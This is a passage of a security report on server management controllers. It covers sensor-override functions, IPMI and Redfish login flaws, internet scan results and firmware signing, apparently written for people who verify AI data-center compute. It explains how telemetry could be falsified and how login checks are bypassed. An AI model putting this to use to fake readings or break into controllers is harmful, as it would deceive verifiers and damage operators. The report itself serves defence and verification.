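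Manufacturing mode is much broader, making all the sensors that use the shared code writable so that factory staff can test a board under conditions that would be slow or risky to create physically. OpenBMC defines the mode as permission to perform any manufacturing-related activity but does not specify who may turn it on, so that depends on the maker's firmware. Intel's manufacturing commands for OpenBMC include one that resets a timer for the mode, which suggests that Intel meant the mode to end automatically.

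A related validation mode has the same effect on sensors, but only if the firmware's maker has enabled it in the build. According to the option's description, makers must turn it off in production firmware.

The last function is the build option "insecure-sensor-override". According to its description, it allows overrides "without any check", and the corresponding constant in OpenBMC's code has both "insecure" and "unrestricted" in its name. The maker chooses whether to enable the option when compiling the firmware. A verifier cannot tell from the readings whether it is on, and would need to know exactly how the maker built the firmware on each machine.

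OpenBMC still has all five functions. The two build options remain in the main code of OpenBMC, with both disabled by default. The functions differ in who can use them and in how much they change:

| Function | What it can change | Who can use it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor | All later readings from one sensor | Anyone who can change the BMC's configuration | Chosen by the board's developer |
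| External sensor | A sensor with no hardware of its own | Host software through IPMI, or another program on the BMC | Program included, but no sensors until the configuration adds them |
| Writable setting | Selected sensors | Users of the IPMI server with sufficient rights | On for external sensors, configurable for fan-drive signals, off for the rest |
| Manufacturing mode | All sensors that use the shared code | Depends on the maker's firmware | Off |
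| Unrestricted override | All sensors that use the shared code, at any time | Any account or program whose request reaches the sensor program | Disabled in the build |

Manufacturers can change the defaults in the public code. Google keeps the unrestricted option disabled by default in its own version of the sensor programs. In 2023, Google restored older override logic in its version of the Redfish server, *bmcweb*, and confirmed that a fan-speed diagnostic passed. An operator can thus have a good reason to allow overrides, so finding the capability in a server's firmware would not by itself show bad intent.

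The defaults also offer little protection against someone who can install firmware, since that person can enable the option or remove the check. They are more useful against an intruder with a limited account.

### The same false value in every protocol

Redfish and IPMI share one internal value, so an override changes what both report, and their agreement doesn't show that the reading is correct. If a GPU server's temperature sensor measures 84 °C and someone overrides it with 45 °C, both protocols report 45 °C. The alarm stays off because the sensor program now bases it on the false value.

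A second copy of a sensor reading can help reveal an override if the copy is made before the point where the override takes effect. The sensor code in Google's version of OpenBMC has an optional feature that also writes readings to shared memory. An outside override changes the value on the message bus but not this second copy, which keeps the last hardware reading, so a program that compared the two could detect the difference. A false value from the kernel driver would still reach both copies. Google describes the feature in its build options as one for storage-drive sensors and disables it by default.

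### How a false temperature changes the fans

Fan control reads temperatures from the same bus, so an override can have a physical effect. The control program compares each temperature with a target and adjusts the fans. A simplified version of the rule, with invented numbers, is

fan speed = 30% + 4% × (T − 70)

where T is the reported temperature in degrees Celsius. At 80 °C, the fans run at 70% of their maximum speed. If someone changes the reported temperature to 72 °C, they slow to 38%. Real controllers also take account of how long the temperature has been off target and how fast it is changing, but they depend on the reported value in the same way.

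The host can be a legitimate source for these temperatures. OpenBMC's *HostSensor* describes a type of sensor in the fan-control program whose value comes from the host over IPMI. This lets the BMC cool a component whose temperature only the host can read, but false data from the host can also change the fan speed without anyone taking over the BMC.

An operator who overrode the temperature to make a busy server look idle would therefore get matching fan speeds without any further effort.

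The server would still produce the same heat. In the example, if airflow is proportional to fan speed, the air would warm up by about 1.8 times as much, so air that normally left 15 °C warmer than it entered would leave nearly 28 °C warmer. A fan's power also varies with roughly the cube of its speed, so the fans would draw only about 16% as much power as they should. An independent thermometer behind the rack could detect the hotter air. The chips might also overheat and slow down, and the operator would then lose some of the computing it was trying to hide.

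OpenBMC's fan-control program has a failsafe mode that runs the fans at a preset speed when the program cannot rely on its sensors. Blocking a temperature reading could trigger this mode and make the fans noticeably faster. A false temperature within the normal range would probably not trigger it, because nothing would indicate a fault.

The physical evidence a false value leaves also depends on where the value enters. If someone altered only the Redfish and IPMI programs, the fans would keep following the true temperature, and their speed would conflict with the reported temperature unless the intruder also falsified the reported fan speed. On liquid-cooled servers, fans do less of the cooling, so a change in their speed has less effect. A false power reading may not affect the fans, because fan control usually follows temperature.

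## IPMI login flaws from 2013 to the 2026 internet scan

Changing a reading over the network usually requires a session on the BMC with enough privileges. IPMI's login should restrict those sessions to people who know a password. In 2013, the security researcher Dan Farmer drew attention to three weaknesses in that login, which manufacturers still ship on servers. In an August 2026 study, Moore measured the old weaknesses again and found new ones in the manufacturers' own code.

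### How an IPMI 2.0 login works

A login is an exchange between a caller, usually an administrator's program, and the BMC.

1. The caller proposes a set of cryptographic methods and asks for a privilege level. The BMC replies with a session number.
2. The caller sends a random number and a username.
3. The BMC replies with a random number of its own and a code calculated from that account's password.
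4. The caller checks the code and sends back a different one, which proves that it knows the password too.
5. The BMC checks the caller's code and opens the session.

The password itself never crosses the network. The code in step 3 is an HMAC, a short value computed from a secret key and a message:

code = HMAC(password; session numbers, random numbers, server ID, privilege level, username)

The random numbers change at every login, so an old recording can't be used to log in again. As Farmer explains in *File under... et tu, IPMI 2.0 specification?*, the designers assumed that both sides already shared the password. The BMC's code lets the caller confirm that it has reached the right server.

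The flaw is that the BMC sends its code before the caller has proved anything, so a stranger can break off the login and keep the code. The stranger knows everything in the formula except the password, and can try passwords on a separate computer until the result matches. The BMC receives only one unfinished login, however many guesses this takes. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) points out that alarms based on repeated failed logins therefore don't detect the guessing.

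The formula also affects how a BMC stores passwords. A well-designed website keeps only a scrambled version that nobody can reverse, but a BMC needs the real password to calculate the code. Moore found that every password store he examined was reversible, though the stores differ in how much one key unlocks. Lenovo's XCC keeps a separate key for each board in a security chip, whereas Supermicro built a single key into firmware that runs on many machines. If a fleet shares one password, an intruder who reads it from one BMC can log in to all of them.

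### What the standard requires and what is a setting

IPMI 2.0 requires the BMC to send the code in step 3. No setting turns this off, and a manufacturer can't remove it without departing from the standard. When a customer's security scan flagged the problem, Supermicro replied that it could do nothing about a weakness in the specification. It offered a non-standard login that worked only with Supermicro's own tool and web page. By 2021 some other manufacturers had workarounds too, but Farmer wrote in *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* that he knew of none that had published its method.

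The caller must name a real account, but this is a weak barrier because manufacturers use well-known default names and, according to Farmer, the BMC's reply reveals whether an account exists. NVIDIA's security researchers confirmed that the flaw was still present and found that they could identify valid usernames from the BMC's response time.

The other two weaknesses are settings. IPMI 2.0 numbers its combinations of cryptographic methods, and number 0, known as cipher suite 0 or cipher zero, has no authentication. A caller who chooses it needs a username but no password. Fortra's *The Backdoor on the Side of Your Server* describes a correction to the specification that changed this option's label from "straight-password" to "no-password". The standard defines the option, but a BMC can refuse it. Many accepted it by default, as the US government warned in a July 2013 alert now on CISA's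 website, *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*. Farmer told Computerworld in 2014 that HP had only recently let customers turn it off.

The third weakness is a login with an empty username. Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs* (2013) reports that many BMCs came with a first account whose name and password were blank. Of the machines Farmer found on the internet that were limited to the older IPMI 1.5, nearly all accepted any account without authentication, and almost all also had the blank account, so a stranger could log in without a name or password.

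### Early surveys

Moore scanned the internet for IPMI in 2013 and found about 308,000 BMCs. Of these, 195,000 supported only IPMI 1.5 and 113,000 supported version 2.0. According to SecurityWeek, 99,000 of the version 2.0 machines gave out the password-derived code and 53,000 accepted cipher suite 0. Hosting companies were the most exposed group, and one US provider had nearly 5,000 BMCs on the open internet (Threatpost, *IPMI protocol BMC vulnerabilities expose thousands of servers to attack*).

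In a separate census, Bonkoski and Halderman (2013), in *Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management*, looked for BMCs' web pages instead of their IPMI service. They scanned all public addresses on May 7, 2013 and counted more than 100,000 Supermicro, Dell and HP controllers, which they recognized by their default web certificates. They had also found that Supermicro's web login copied usernames and passwords into memory without checking their length, which let an intruder take over the BMC without logging in. The flaw appeared in 30 of 64 firmware images, covering 135 models. Moore estimates that roughly 40% of the controllers in that census were vulnerable.

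Farmer repeated the IPMI scan a year later. He found 230,000 BMCs and concluded that attackers could get into more than 90% of them through a handful of basic weaknesses, according to The Register's *207 thousand lights-out boxes are STILL hackable* (2014). Around 60% of the BMCs running IPMI 2.0 accepted cipher suite 0.

### Examining firmware from 40 vendors

Moore began his 2026 study by collecting 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and using AI models to search the code for flaws. The work took about a month and 38 billion tokens, the units of text that a model processes. He used half of the tokens to measure how common the flaws were and only 6% to develop exploits.

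He gave the same code to several models and treated agreement between them as a sign that a finding was real. In one test, eight models examined a module of HPE firmware for which he had a hand-checked list of 12 points. All eight reported the leaked password code, but two other points were each reported by only one model, so relying on agreement alone would have discarded them. The models also overstated some problems, so each lead had to survive an attempt to disprove it, and most did not.

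The study confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors, of which 9 were critical and 14 high in severity. Moore demonstrated code running on a target 15 times, using nine physical servers from two vendors, so he probably confirmed most of the findings without attacking a physical machine. Some of the findings are not flaws in BMCs. Eleven concern Lantronix, which makes remote-console equipment, and nine concern Eaton, which makes power equipment. A verifier who checks BMC readings against a networked power meter may therefore be relying on a device with security flaws of its own.

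Most of the findings require a valid login. Four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, do not, and they end with administrator rights.

### How the new login flaws arise

IPMI's designers gave each step of the login one job, and the login is secure only if the firmware enforces every step in order. Moore found several ways that firmware fails to do this. Some firmware checks the caller's choice of login method in one part of a message but stores it from another, so it can approve a login that requires a password and then open one that doesn't. Other firmware accepts the caller's final proof even if the earlier steps never happened, and compares it with leftover or default values. In some cases the login depends on a constant that is the same in every copy of the firmware. In others, a caller can reassign a session that is already open.

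A related flaw in three vendors' firmware affects telemetry directly. The BMC and its client agree to encrypt and authenticate a session, but the BMC then accepts messages that have neither protection. It identifies the session only by a number that every message carries unencrypted. A collector that polls a BMC keeps a session open, so an intruder who learned the number could send commands with the collector's rights. Moore found predictable or fixed session numbers on 15.9% of the internet hosts and 22.4% of the corporate devices. Giving the collector an account that can only read sensors would limit the damage, though other flaws in the study let a low-privilege session gain administrator rights.

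In 2021, Google security researchers found a similar flaw in OpenBMC that let a caller obtain an administrator's session by manipulating the IPMI login. It received the maximum severity score of 10, and OpenBMC's developers fixed it with five code changes. Moore groups it with flaws in which the sender's message determines whether the BMC checks for encryption and authentication. According to Moore, it was the only new flaw in the protocol layer published between 2013 and his own study.

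*Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company runZero, lists OpenBMC among the affected products despite the 2021 repair, along with firmware from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu. The company is withholding technical details until the manufacturers have had time to respond. Moore expects OpenBMC to become more common and names Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies among its users. Shared code makes a common-mode failure more likely, since one flaw can affect servers from several manufacturers. One repair can also help all of them if each manufacturer adopts it.

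### The 2026 scans

For the internet scan, Moore built a list of 170,869 addresses, mainly from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Of these, 126,151 answered, and 40,634 answered IPMI. Among the 40,634:

- 24,129, or 59.4%, gave out the password-derived code.
- 7,614, or 18.7%, accepted a login with no identity.
- 697, or 1.7%, completed a session through cipher suite 0.

Cipher suite 0 thus rarely allows a login now. About half of the 40,634 still listed it as an option, but few would complete a login with it, so a scan that checked only the listed options could overstate the problem.

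The second sample came from corporate inventories and contained 130,448 devices, nearly all of them BMCs. Moore's scanner checked both samples for the same flaws without changing anything on the devices. He then compared the number of devices a stranger could take over through already known flaws with the number after adding his own findings. The comparison for the internet sample covers 125,430 devices, slightly fewer than the 126,151 above.

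| | Internet (125,430 devices) | Corporate (130,448 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover without a credential, flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Takeover without a credential, new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave out the password-derived code | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The last row is separate from the other two, because obtaining the code gives access only if the password is weak enough to guess.

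These rates depend heavily on what Moore counted. The slides with the 125,430 total also list 50,945 internet devices that answered IPMI. On that base, about 46% gave out the code, well below 59.4%. In the slides for a second talk, Moore counted default and weak passwords as easy ways in. The new flaws then raised the internet share from 8% to 21% and the corporate share from 12% to 30%. The internet share grew less than threefold by this measure, compared with more than elevenfold in the table. The new flaws added little risk to a fleet with factory passwords, because strangers could already get in.

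The security company Lava found a similar rate of leaked codes in a study that Help Net Security reported in July 2026. Its researchers identified 36,872 BMCs that answered on the internet and obtained the code from 24,650 of them, or about 67%. They judged that someone with public word lists or knowledge of the factory formats could recover a password from about a third of the codes.

The number of exposed machines that gave out the code has fallen from 99,000 in 2013 to about 24,000. In 2013, 88% of IPMI 2.0 machines gave it out. The later figures use slightly different bases, so the fall in the rate is less certain than the fall in the number. All these counts are minimums, because a scanner gets the code only if it tries a username that exists.

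### What the samples can show

Moore identified 27,796 of the internet hosts that answered, or 22%, as decoys that security researchers run to attract intruders. He did not test them for flaws but left them in the total, which lowers every internet rate. Without them, the share open to takeover would be about 29%, almost exactly the corporate figure.

Even with the decoys removed, about 2.5% of the internet devices would be open through flaws known before the study, compared with 8.3% of the corporate ones. Moore attributes the lower rates on the internet to survivor bias. Intruders have had years to find BMCs with well-known flaws, so many of those machines have probably been repaired, disconnected or wrecked. Nobody was attacking or repairing the new flaws yet, which would explain why both samples have them at the same rate.

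The match could still be a coincidence, since the two samples seem to contain different equipment. About two-thirds of the codes captured on the internet used an older cryptographic method called MD5, while 99.5% of the corporate ones used SHA-1. The corporate inventories also don't come from a random selection of companies. Even so, the corporate sample is probably the better guide to what an intruder would find inside an ordinary company's network.

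Neither sample shows how many AI data centers are vulnerable. Moore did not sort the devices by what their servers were used for, and a large AI operator that keeps its BMCs off the internet would not appear in his internet scan. His firmware findings apply to AI data centers better than his rates do, because an AI server that runs an affected version has the flaw whether or not a scanner can reach it.

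Lava has the most direct evidence about AI hardware. Its researchers tested two neighboring addresses at a US company that rents out whole GPU servers and whose published policy permits such tests. Both servers had current Supermicro boards, and the researchers recovered a password in the factory format from each. They stopped there and reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure. The tests show that the 2013 flaw affects recent GPU machines, though two servers are too few to support an estimate for the industry. The researchers also told Techzine that several customers can share one physical GPU server, so a single compromise may affect all of them.

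There is less evidence that intruders have used these flaws. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2013-4786* (2013), includes a CISA assessment from October 2026 that lists no exploitation of the leaked code. But guessing a password offline leaves no failed logins on the BMC, so an owner would probably not notice it. Lava found one HPE login page where somebody had replaced the security notice with a ransom demand. That person changed what a BMC displayed, though the text was not a sensor reading. Neither Moore nor Lava reports a case of falsified telemetry.

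### Unique credentials

A unique password on every BMC stops an intruder from using one password across the fleet, but each password can still be easy to guess. Supermicro replaced its shared factory password with a different one for each machine, using 10 capital letters, which allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, or about 39 billion guesses a second. At that speed, trying every combination of 16 random letters and digits would take about 39 billion years. A long, random password therefore protects against guessing even though the BMC still gives out the code.

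HPE's factory passwords have only eight characters. Moore recovered them from 694 working machines at 84 organizations, almost all running iLO 4, an older generation. He had searched fully only for passwords made of digits, and newer machines may also use letters, so the result does not show that their owners changed the passwords. Lava's researchers searched the mixed format in 32 seconds per captured code, using eight GPUs.

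Moore also recommends a unique username, so that a stranger cannot easily request the code. The timing differences that NVIDIA found could undermine this protection on some machines. Neither a long password nor an unusual username protects against the flaws that skip the password check.

### Separate management networks

Bonkoski and Halderman advised operators in 2013 to put BMCs on an isolated network and never connect them directly to the internet. Lava and runZero still give much the same advice. Administrators can reach such a network through a VPN or a single guarded computer. Isolation blocks the outsiders that an internet scan imitates, and it is the most useful immediate protection against flaws that manufacturers have not yet fixed.

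A private IPMI network does little against an intruder who has already compromised a server. Farmer warned in *IPMI: Freight Train to Hell* (2013) that compromised servers have full access to that network. An intruder could use a host's internal connection to reach its BMC, and from there reach every other BMC on the same network. Moore therefore recommends turning off that internal connection, using dedicated network ports, and giving each BMC its own virtual network so that it can't reach the others. Operators of large fleets may find that last step laborious, and the central management software still needs a route to every machine.

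Attackers can also reach a BMC through that software. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, a program that cloud operators use to set up physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could make Ironic send commands to that server's BMC. Isolating the management network would not block these commands, because Ironic has a legitimate connection to that network. BTW Media notes that responsibility is also often divided among a manufacturer that chooses the defaults, an integrator that connects the cables and an operator that writes the firewall rules.

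A verifier has reason to want the network isolated, even though isolation does not stop a dishonest operator. On a poorly isolated network, an operator caught with false readings could blame an unknown intruder, and the verifier might be unable to disprove that claim.

### Turning IPMI off

Moore's first recommendation is to disable IPMI over the network wherever the server allows it and use only Redfish. This removes both the leaked code and the new IPMI login flaws. Some servers lack the option, and an operator may depend on older software that uses IPMI. Farmer noted in 2021 that manufacturers had added Redfish without removing IPMI, so servers ran both and an intruder had more to attack.

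Redfish is safer than IPMI but more exposed. It answered on 84,765 of the 126,151 internet hosts, about twice as many as IPMI. Moore found five flaws in Redfish and related web software, one of which gives full control of the device without a login. Intruders have already used another Redfish flaw, a login bypass in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. In 2025, it became the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities with known attacks.

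## The AMI MegaRAC login bypass of 2025

The MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let a caller without a password take administrative control of a BMC through Redfish. AMI disclosed it on March 11, 2025, with the maximum severity score of 10.0, and released a fix to server makers. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, gave a technical account of it in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. Because several server makers license MegaRAC, the programming error affected several brands at once, and each had to issue its own fix.

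### A false claim to be the host

Redfish normally requires a login. MegaRAC can be set to skip it for requests that arrive over the internal link between the controller and its host, on the assumption that only the host can use that link.

MegaRAC used an address contained in a request to determine whether the request had come over the internal link. But the sender can write that part of the request, so a caller elsewhere on the network could pose as the host and avoid the login. The CVE Program's official record, *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), classes the error as "authentication bypass by spoofing". The security company Greenbone describes the typical case of this error as a program that accepts a network address as proof of identity, although senders can often forge one.

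A strong password did not prevent the attack, because the flaw let an attacker skip the password check. On an HPE server with the latest firmware, Eclypsium's researchers used the flaw to create an administrator account, which gave them access to the BMC's web page and all its remote functions.

Isolating the BMCs reduced the danger only partly. Eclypsium calculated that the severity score fell from 10.0 to 9.4 if an intruder had to be on a neighboring network instead of the open internet. An intruder who controlled a host could also use the flaw against that server's BMC over the internal link. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack, and the CVE Program includes this assessment in its record. Automation matters for telemetry because falsifying a fleet's readings means reaching thousands of controllers.

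### The 2023 flaw and its repair

AMI had already fixed a very similar error. CVE-2023-34329, which Eclypsium disclosed in July 2023, also let a caller pose as the host by misstating where a request came from. According to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*, this worked on systems that allowed access without a login over the internal link. A second flaw disclosed at the same time let a caller run code on the BMC through a function that AMI probably meant only for its own developers but left on by default. An outsider could combine the two flaws to gain full control.

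AMI fixed the 2023 flaws with MegaRAC versions 12.4 and 13.2. The 2025 flaw affected versions 12.0 to 12.6 and 13.0 to 13.4, so customers who had installed those versions to fix the 2023 flaws were still exposed until they installed 12.7 or 13.5.

Eclypsium found that the first repair fixed the original problem, but it could not tell whether the new flaw came from an incomplete fix or from a change elsewhere in the firmware. The new flaw arose where several of the BMC's internal programs interact, which made its origin hard to trace. AMI's list of affected versions starts before the 2023 repair. If the list is right for every version, the flaw existed before the repair, which missed it. However, a manufacturer may list a whole series without testing each release, so the list is only weak evidence.

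Outsiders can study MegaRAC unusually closely. Eclypsium says a leak of AMI's internal files, including firmware source code, made much of its 2023 research possible. Moore dates the leak to 2021 and links it to a breach by the RansomExx ransomware group. Anyone else who has the files can also look for flaws, and a flaw in the shared code may be exploitable on several brands of hardware.

### One firmware under many names

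runZero names 15 companies with MegaRAC in at least some of their products, including AMD, Asus, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo, NVIDIA and Quanta. Eclypsium confirmed the 2025 flaw on three makers' equipment, with different degrees of certainty:

- On the HPE Cray XD670, a server that holds eight NVIDIA GPUs, it tested two firmware versions on a physical machine and a third, the latest, in an emulator.
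- On the Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U, it tested the firmware only in an emulator.
- For an ASRock Rack device, it only read the code.

SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* adds Lenovo to the list of makers confirmed to have affected products. Gigabyte and the storage company NetApp later listed affected products too.

A server's brand does not reliably indicate who wrote its BMC firmware. HPE has its own firmware, iLO, but its XD670 runs AMI's. Dell appears in runZero's list, yet BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* reports that Dell considered itself unaffected because it uses its own iDRAC firmware. NetApp (2025) first listed eight models of its StorageGRID storage appliance as affected, then cleared four of them 26 days after opening its investigation.

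For some servers, updates pass through another company between the board maker and the customer. The German company Thomas-Krenn sells systems based on Asus and Supermicro boards. Its *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085* says that the company tests updates before offering them, and that customers who cannot wait can go to Asus or Supermicro. A fix for an Asus-based system therefore passed from AMI to Asus to Thomas-Krenn before reaching the customer, unless the customer went directly to Asus.

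Thomas-Krenn's Supermicro-based systems did not have the flaw, but Supermicro also depends on AMI for the firmware that boots the host. AMI's advisory on the MegaRAC flaw also covered a separate flaw in this boot firmware, and Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) lists three Supermicro motherboards that needed a fix for it.

### How long the repairs took

AMI's release on March 11 protected nobody until a server maker had adapted it and a customer had installed the result. Installation means taking machines out of service, as Eclypsium points out, so large operators could not do it everywhere at once. The makers moved at very different speeds:

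| Maker and product | Step | Date in 2025 | Days after AMI's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE Cray XD670 | Security bulletin | March 20 | 9 |
| Lenovo | Repair released | April 17 | 37 |
| Gigabyte servers and motherboards | Advisory with repaired version numbers | April 25 | 45 |
| NetApp HCI, two groups of models | Decision not to repair | May 15 | 65 |
| NetApp StorageGRID, four models | Repair released | July 30 | 141 |

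The HPE date comes from TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers*, and the Lenovo date comes from a Network World article quoted in itwbennett's *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*. A company may issue an advisory before a patch is ready. SecurityWeek counted Lenovo among the companies with an advisory in March, weeks before its patch seems to have appeared. Asus patches for four motherboards were dated March 12 to 28, but Network World saw them only in late April and could not confirm when Asus had posted them.

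NetApp advised StorageGRID customers who were waiting for a fix to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict access to it. Unplugging the port would also cut off the out-of-band readings, so a verifier who relied on them might have to either use data from a vulnerable BMC or go without it.

Inconsistent version numbers make it hard to confirm that a fleet is up to date. AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5, but GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists four different numbers, depending on the BMC chip, the type of video port and whether the server has an Arm processor. One of them, 12.61.35, looks older than 12.7 if read as a decimal. HPE and Asus also use their own numbering. An inspector with a list of installed versions would need each maker to match its numbers to AMI's or confirm which versions contain the fix.

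Cloudflare, which runs a large network of data centers, had this problem with earlier BMC flaws. It asked Quanta, one of its manufacturers, to check the firmware on some of its servers, and learned that only certain versions had the flaws. Cloudflare then had to check with its other manufacturers.

### Exposed devices

In March 2025, Eclypsium searched Shodan and found about 1,000 MegaRAC controllers on the open internet. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110, identified by security certificates that Censys believed AMI had issued. The two companies searched in different ways, so the higher figure does not show that exposure grew. Neither could tell which firmware version a device was running, so some may already have been patched.

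Estimates of how many devices use AMI's BMC firmware are much larger and rougher. Eclypsium referred to hundreds of thousands of servers in 2023, while SecurityWeek referred to millions of devices.

### What is known about the attacks

Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it disclosed the flaw. On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025) added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, citing "evidence of active exploitation". Federal civilian agencies had until July 16 to apply the vendors' fixes or stop using the affected products, according to NIST's National Vulnerability Database. NetApp released its StorageGRID fix two weeks after that deadline.

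CISA did not publish its evidence, identify the attackers or victims, or say how many servers the attackers reached or what they did there. GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "Unknown". Ars Technica's June 2025 article, *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, found no public details either. Eclypsium suggested that state-backed groups were responsible, but TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* makes clear that this was speculation. Eclypsium sells products that detect such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the threat appears.

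Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes CISA's listing of the MegaRAC flaw as the first for a BMC, but earlier attacks on BMCs were known. Moore's history of BMC attacks includes intrusions through a 2017 flaw in HPE's iLO and the JungleSec ransomware of 2018. CISA requires evidence of exploitation before it adds an entry, so the listing is good evidence that somebody used the MegaRAC flaw against real systems.

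None of this is evidence of false telemetry, and no public account of the attacks mentions sensor readings. An intruder with an administrator account could try to change readings by using the override functions described earlier or installing altered firmware, but one who wanted to steal data or demand a ransom would have little reason to do so. The victims also might not have checked for false readings. Eclypsium advises operators to watch the BMC's logs for new accounts, which could reveal this break-in but would not show whether a reading was true.

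### MegaRAC and other shared firmware in 2026

stack.watch, a site that tracks published flaws, counted 18 in MegaRAC in 2023, eight in 2024, one in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026. The decline partly reflects how much attention researchers gave the product. A clean public record could have misled a verifier that summer, because the details of the flaws that Moore had found in MegaRAC were still unpublished. AMI's first numbered advisory of the year, AMI's *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026), appeared on September 8 and covered only its boot firmware.

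Responsibility for future repairs also passed to Lattice Semiconductor when it completed its purchase of AMI on July 27, 2026. AMI (2026) promised to keep supporting its existing platforms.

Server makers that switch from MegaRAC to OpenBMC still rely on a shared codebase, though OpenBMC's code is public and a verifier can inspect it. On September 15, 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let a caller bypass the login and gain higher privileges.

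The same problem exists in the host's boot firmware. In October 2026, Ars Technica reported a flaw with a severity of 9.5 in boot firmware used by most server makers, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). Two servers with unrelated BMC firmware could therefore still share a weakness on the host side, where in-band readings originate.

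### Why different brands may not be independent

A verifier might ask an operator to buy servers from several makers so that one flaw could not expose the whole fleet. This works only if the servers don't all run firmware from the same developer. Suppose a fleet has four brands, and each developer's current release has a one-in-ten chance of containing an undiscovered login bypass. The chance that all four brands are vulnerable at once is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, if four developers work independently, but one in ten if AMI wrote the firmware for all four.

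Separate authors are not fully independent either, because they implement the same standards and can make the same mistakes. Three development teams, for example, separately made the error with unprotected IPMI messages described earlier. Brands can also share hardware. Moore ran six firmware images from four vendors on one emulated BMC chip, the AST2600. The true chance of a common failure among four authors is therefore higher than one in 10,000, but nobody has measured it.

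Truly separate firmware would limit how much of the fleet's telemetry an intruder could falsify through one flaw. It could also help expose false readings, because the power use of servers working on the same training job tends to rise and fall together. If half of them had uncompromised controllers, the false readings from the other half might stand out. A verifier would still not get two readings of the same server, since each server has only one BMC.

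AI operators have practical reasons not to mix brands in this way. Eclypsium notes that data centers usually standardize on one hardware configuration, so thousands of machines may have the same vulnerable setup. Mixing brands also does little against a dishonest operator, who can log in without exploiting a flaw.

A verifier who wanted independent firmware would have to ask who wrote the BMC code in each server model and which version it runs, then compare authors instead of brands. But the operator's inventory usually gets the version number from the BMC itself, and altered firmware could report the number of a repaired release. The verifier would need evidence of what is stored in the BMC's flash chip, and whether that evidence is available depends on how the server checks its firmware.

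## Supermicro's firmware signature checks

Because altered BMC firmware can misreport its own version, server makers try to stop it from running. They sign each firmware image, and the BMC checks the signature before installing the image. Some servers also have a root of trust, a component that checks the firmware again at boot, before it runs, and that later checks depend on. Some devices can also attest their firmware to an outside party.

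Supermicro signs its BMC firmware, and some of its boards have a root of trust. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the company fixed its signature check three times because researchers kept finding ways to bypass it.

### From a signed image to an attestation

To sign a firmware image, the maker runs it through a hash function, which produces a short value that changes if any of the data changes. The maker then signs that value with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits the data. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved the data that was hashed, but it is not evidence about any data left out of the hash.

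Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes how Supermicro's BMCs check an update. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the new image. It then reads a table in the new image that lists the image's parts, and hashes the signed parts as if they were one file:

digest = SHA-512(part₁ ‖ part₂ ‖ … ‖ partₙ)

Here ‖ joins the parts end to end. The BMC installs the image if the signature matches the digest. The hash function, SHA-512, and the signature method, RSA-4096, are both standard. The researchers did not break either of them, nor did they steal Supermicro's private key.

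This check covers only firmware images that arrive through the update program. Someone with physical access could write directly to the BMC's flash chip, so a secure design also checks the firmware each time the BMC starts. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on root-of-trust flaws, describes this process, called secure boot. Permanent code in the BMC chip verifies the first stage of the firmware, using a public key that nobody can change. Each stage then verifies the next. If one stage skips this check, the later stages are unprotected at boot.

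OpenBMC lacked secure boot for a long time. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* (Engel, 2019) proposed a chain of trust that starts in the AST2600, a widely used BMC chip, and extends through the bootloader to the Linux kernel. OpenBMC added support for signing the first loader in 2023, so servers with earlier versions may not check firmware at boot.

Secure boot protects the device, but a remote verifier cannot tell whether it took place. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that remote attestation addresses this by letting an outside party check the device's state. Each boot stage hashes the next one before running it, and the root of trust signs the resulting measurements. The verifier compares them with the values expected for a known release. In the designs that *Mjolnir* covers, the signing keys depend on the measurements, so altered firmware receives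 different keys and cannot sign as the original.

### Why genuine firmware can still report false readings

A maker can sign firmware that has serious flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in BMC firmware used in data centers, and nine working exploits that they built. The MegaRAC login bypass was also in firmware that AMI had released. A signature check would have accepted that firmware, and attestation would have correctly identified it as genuine.

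An intruder can also take over genuine firmware while it runs and change only what is in memory. The image in the flash chip stays the same, so its hash still matches. Restarting the BMC would remove the intruder's code but would not correct the readings the BMC had already sent.

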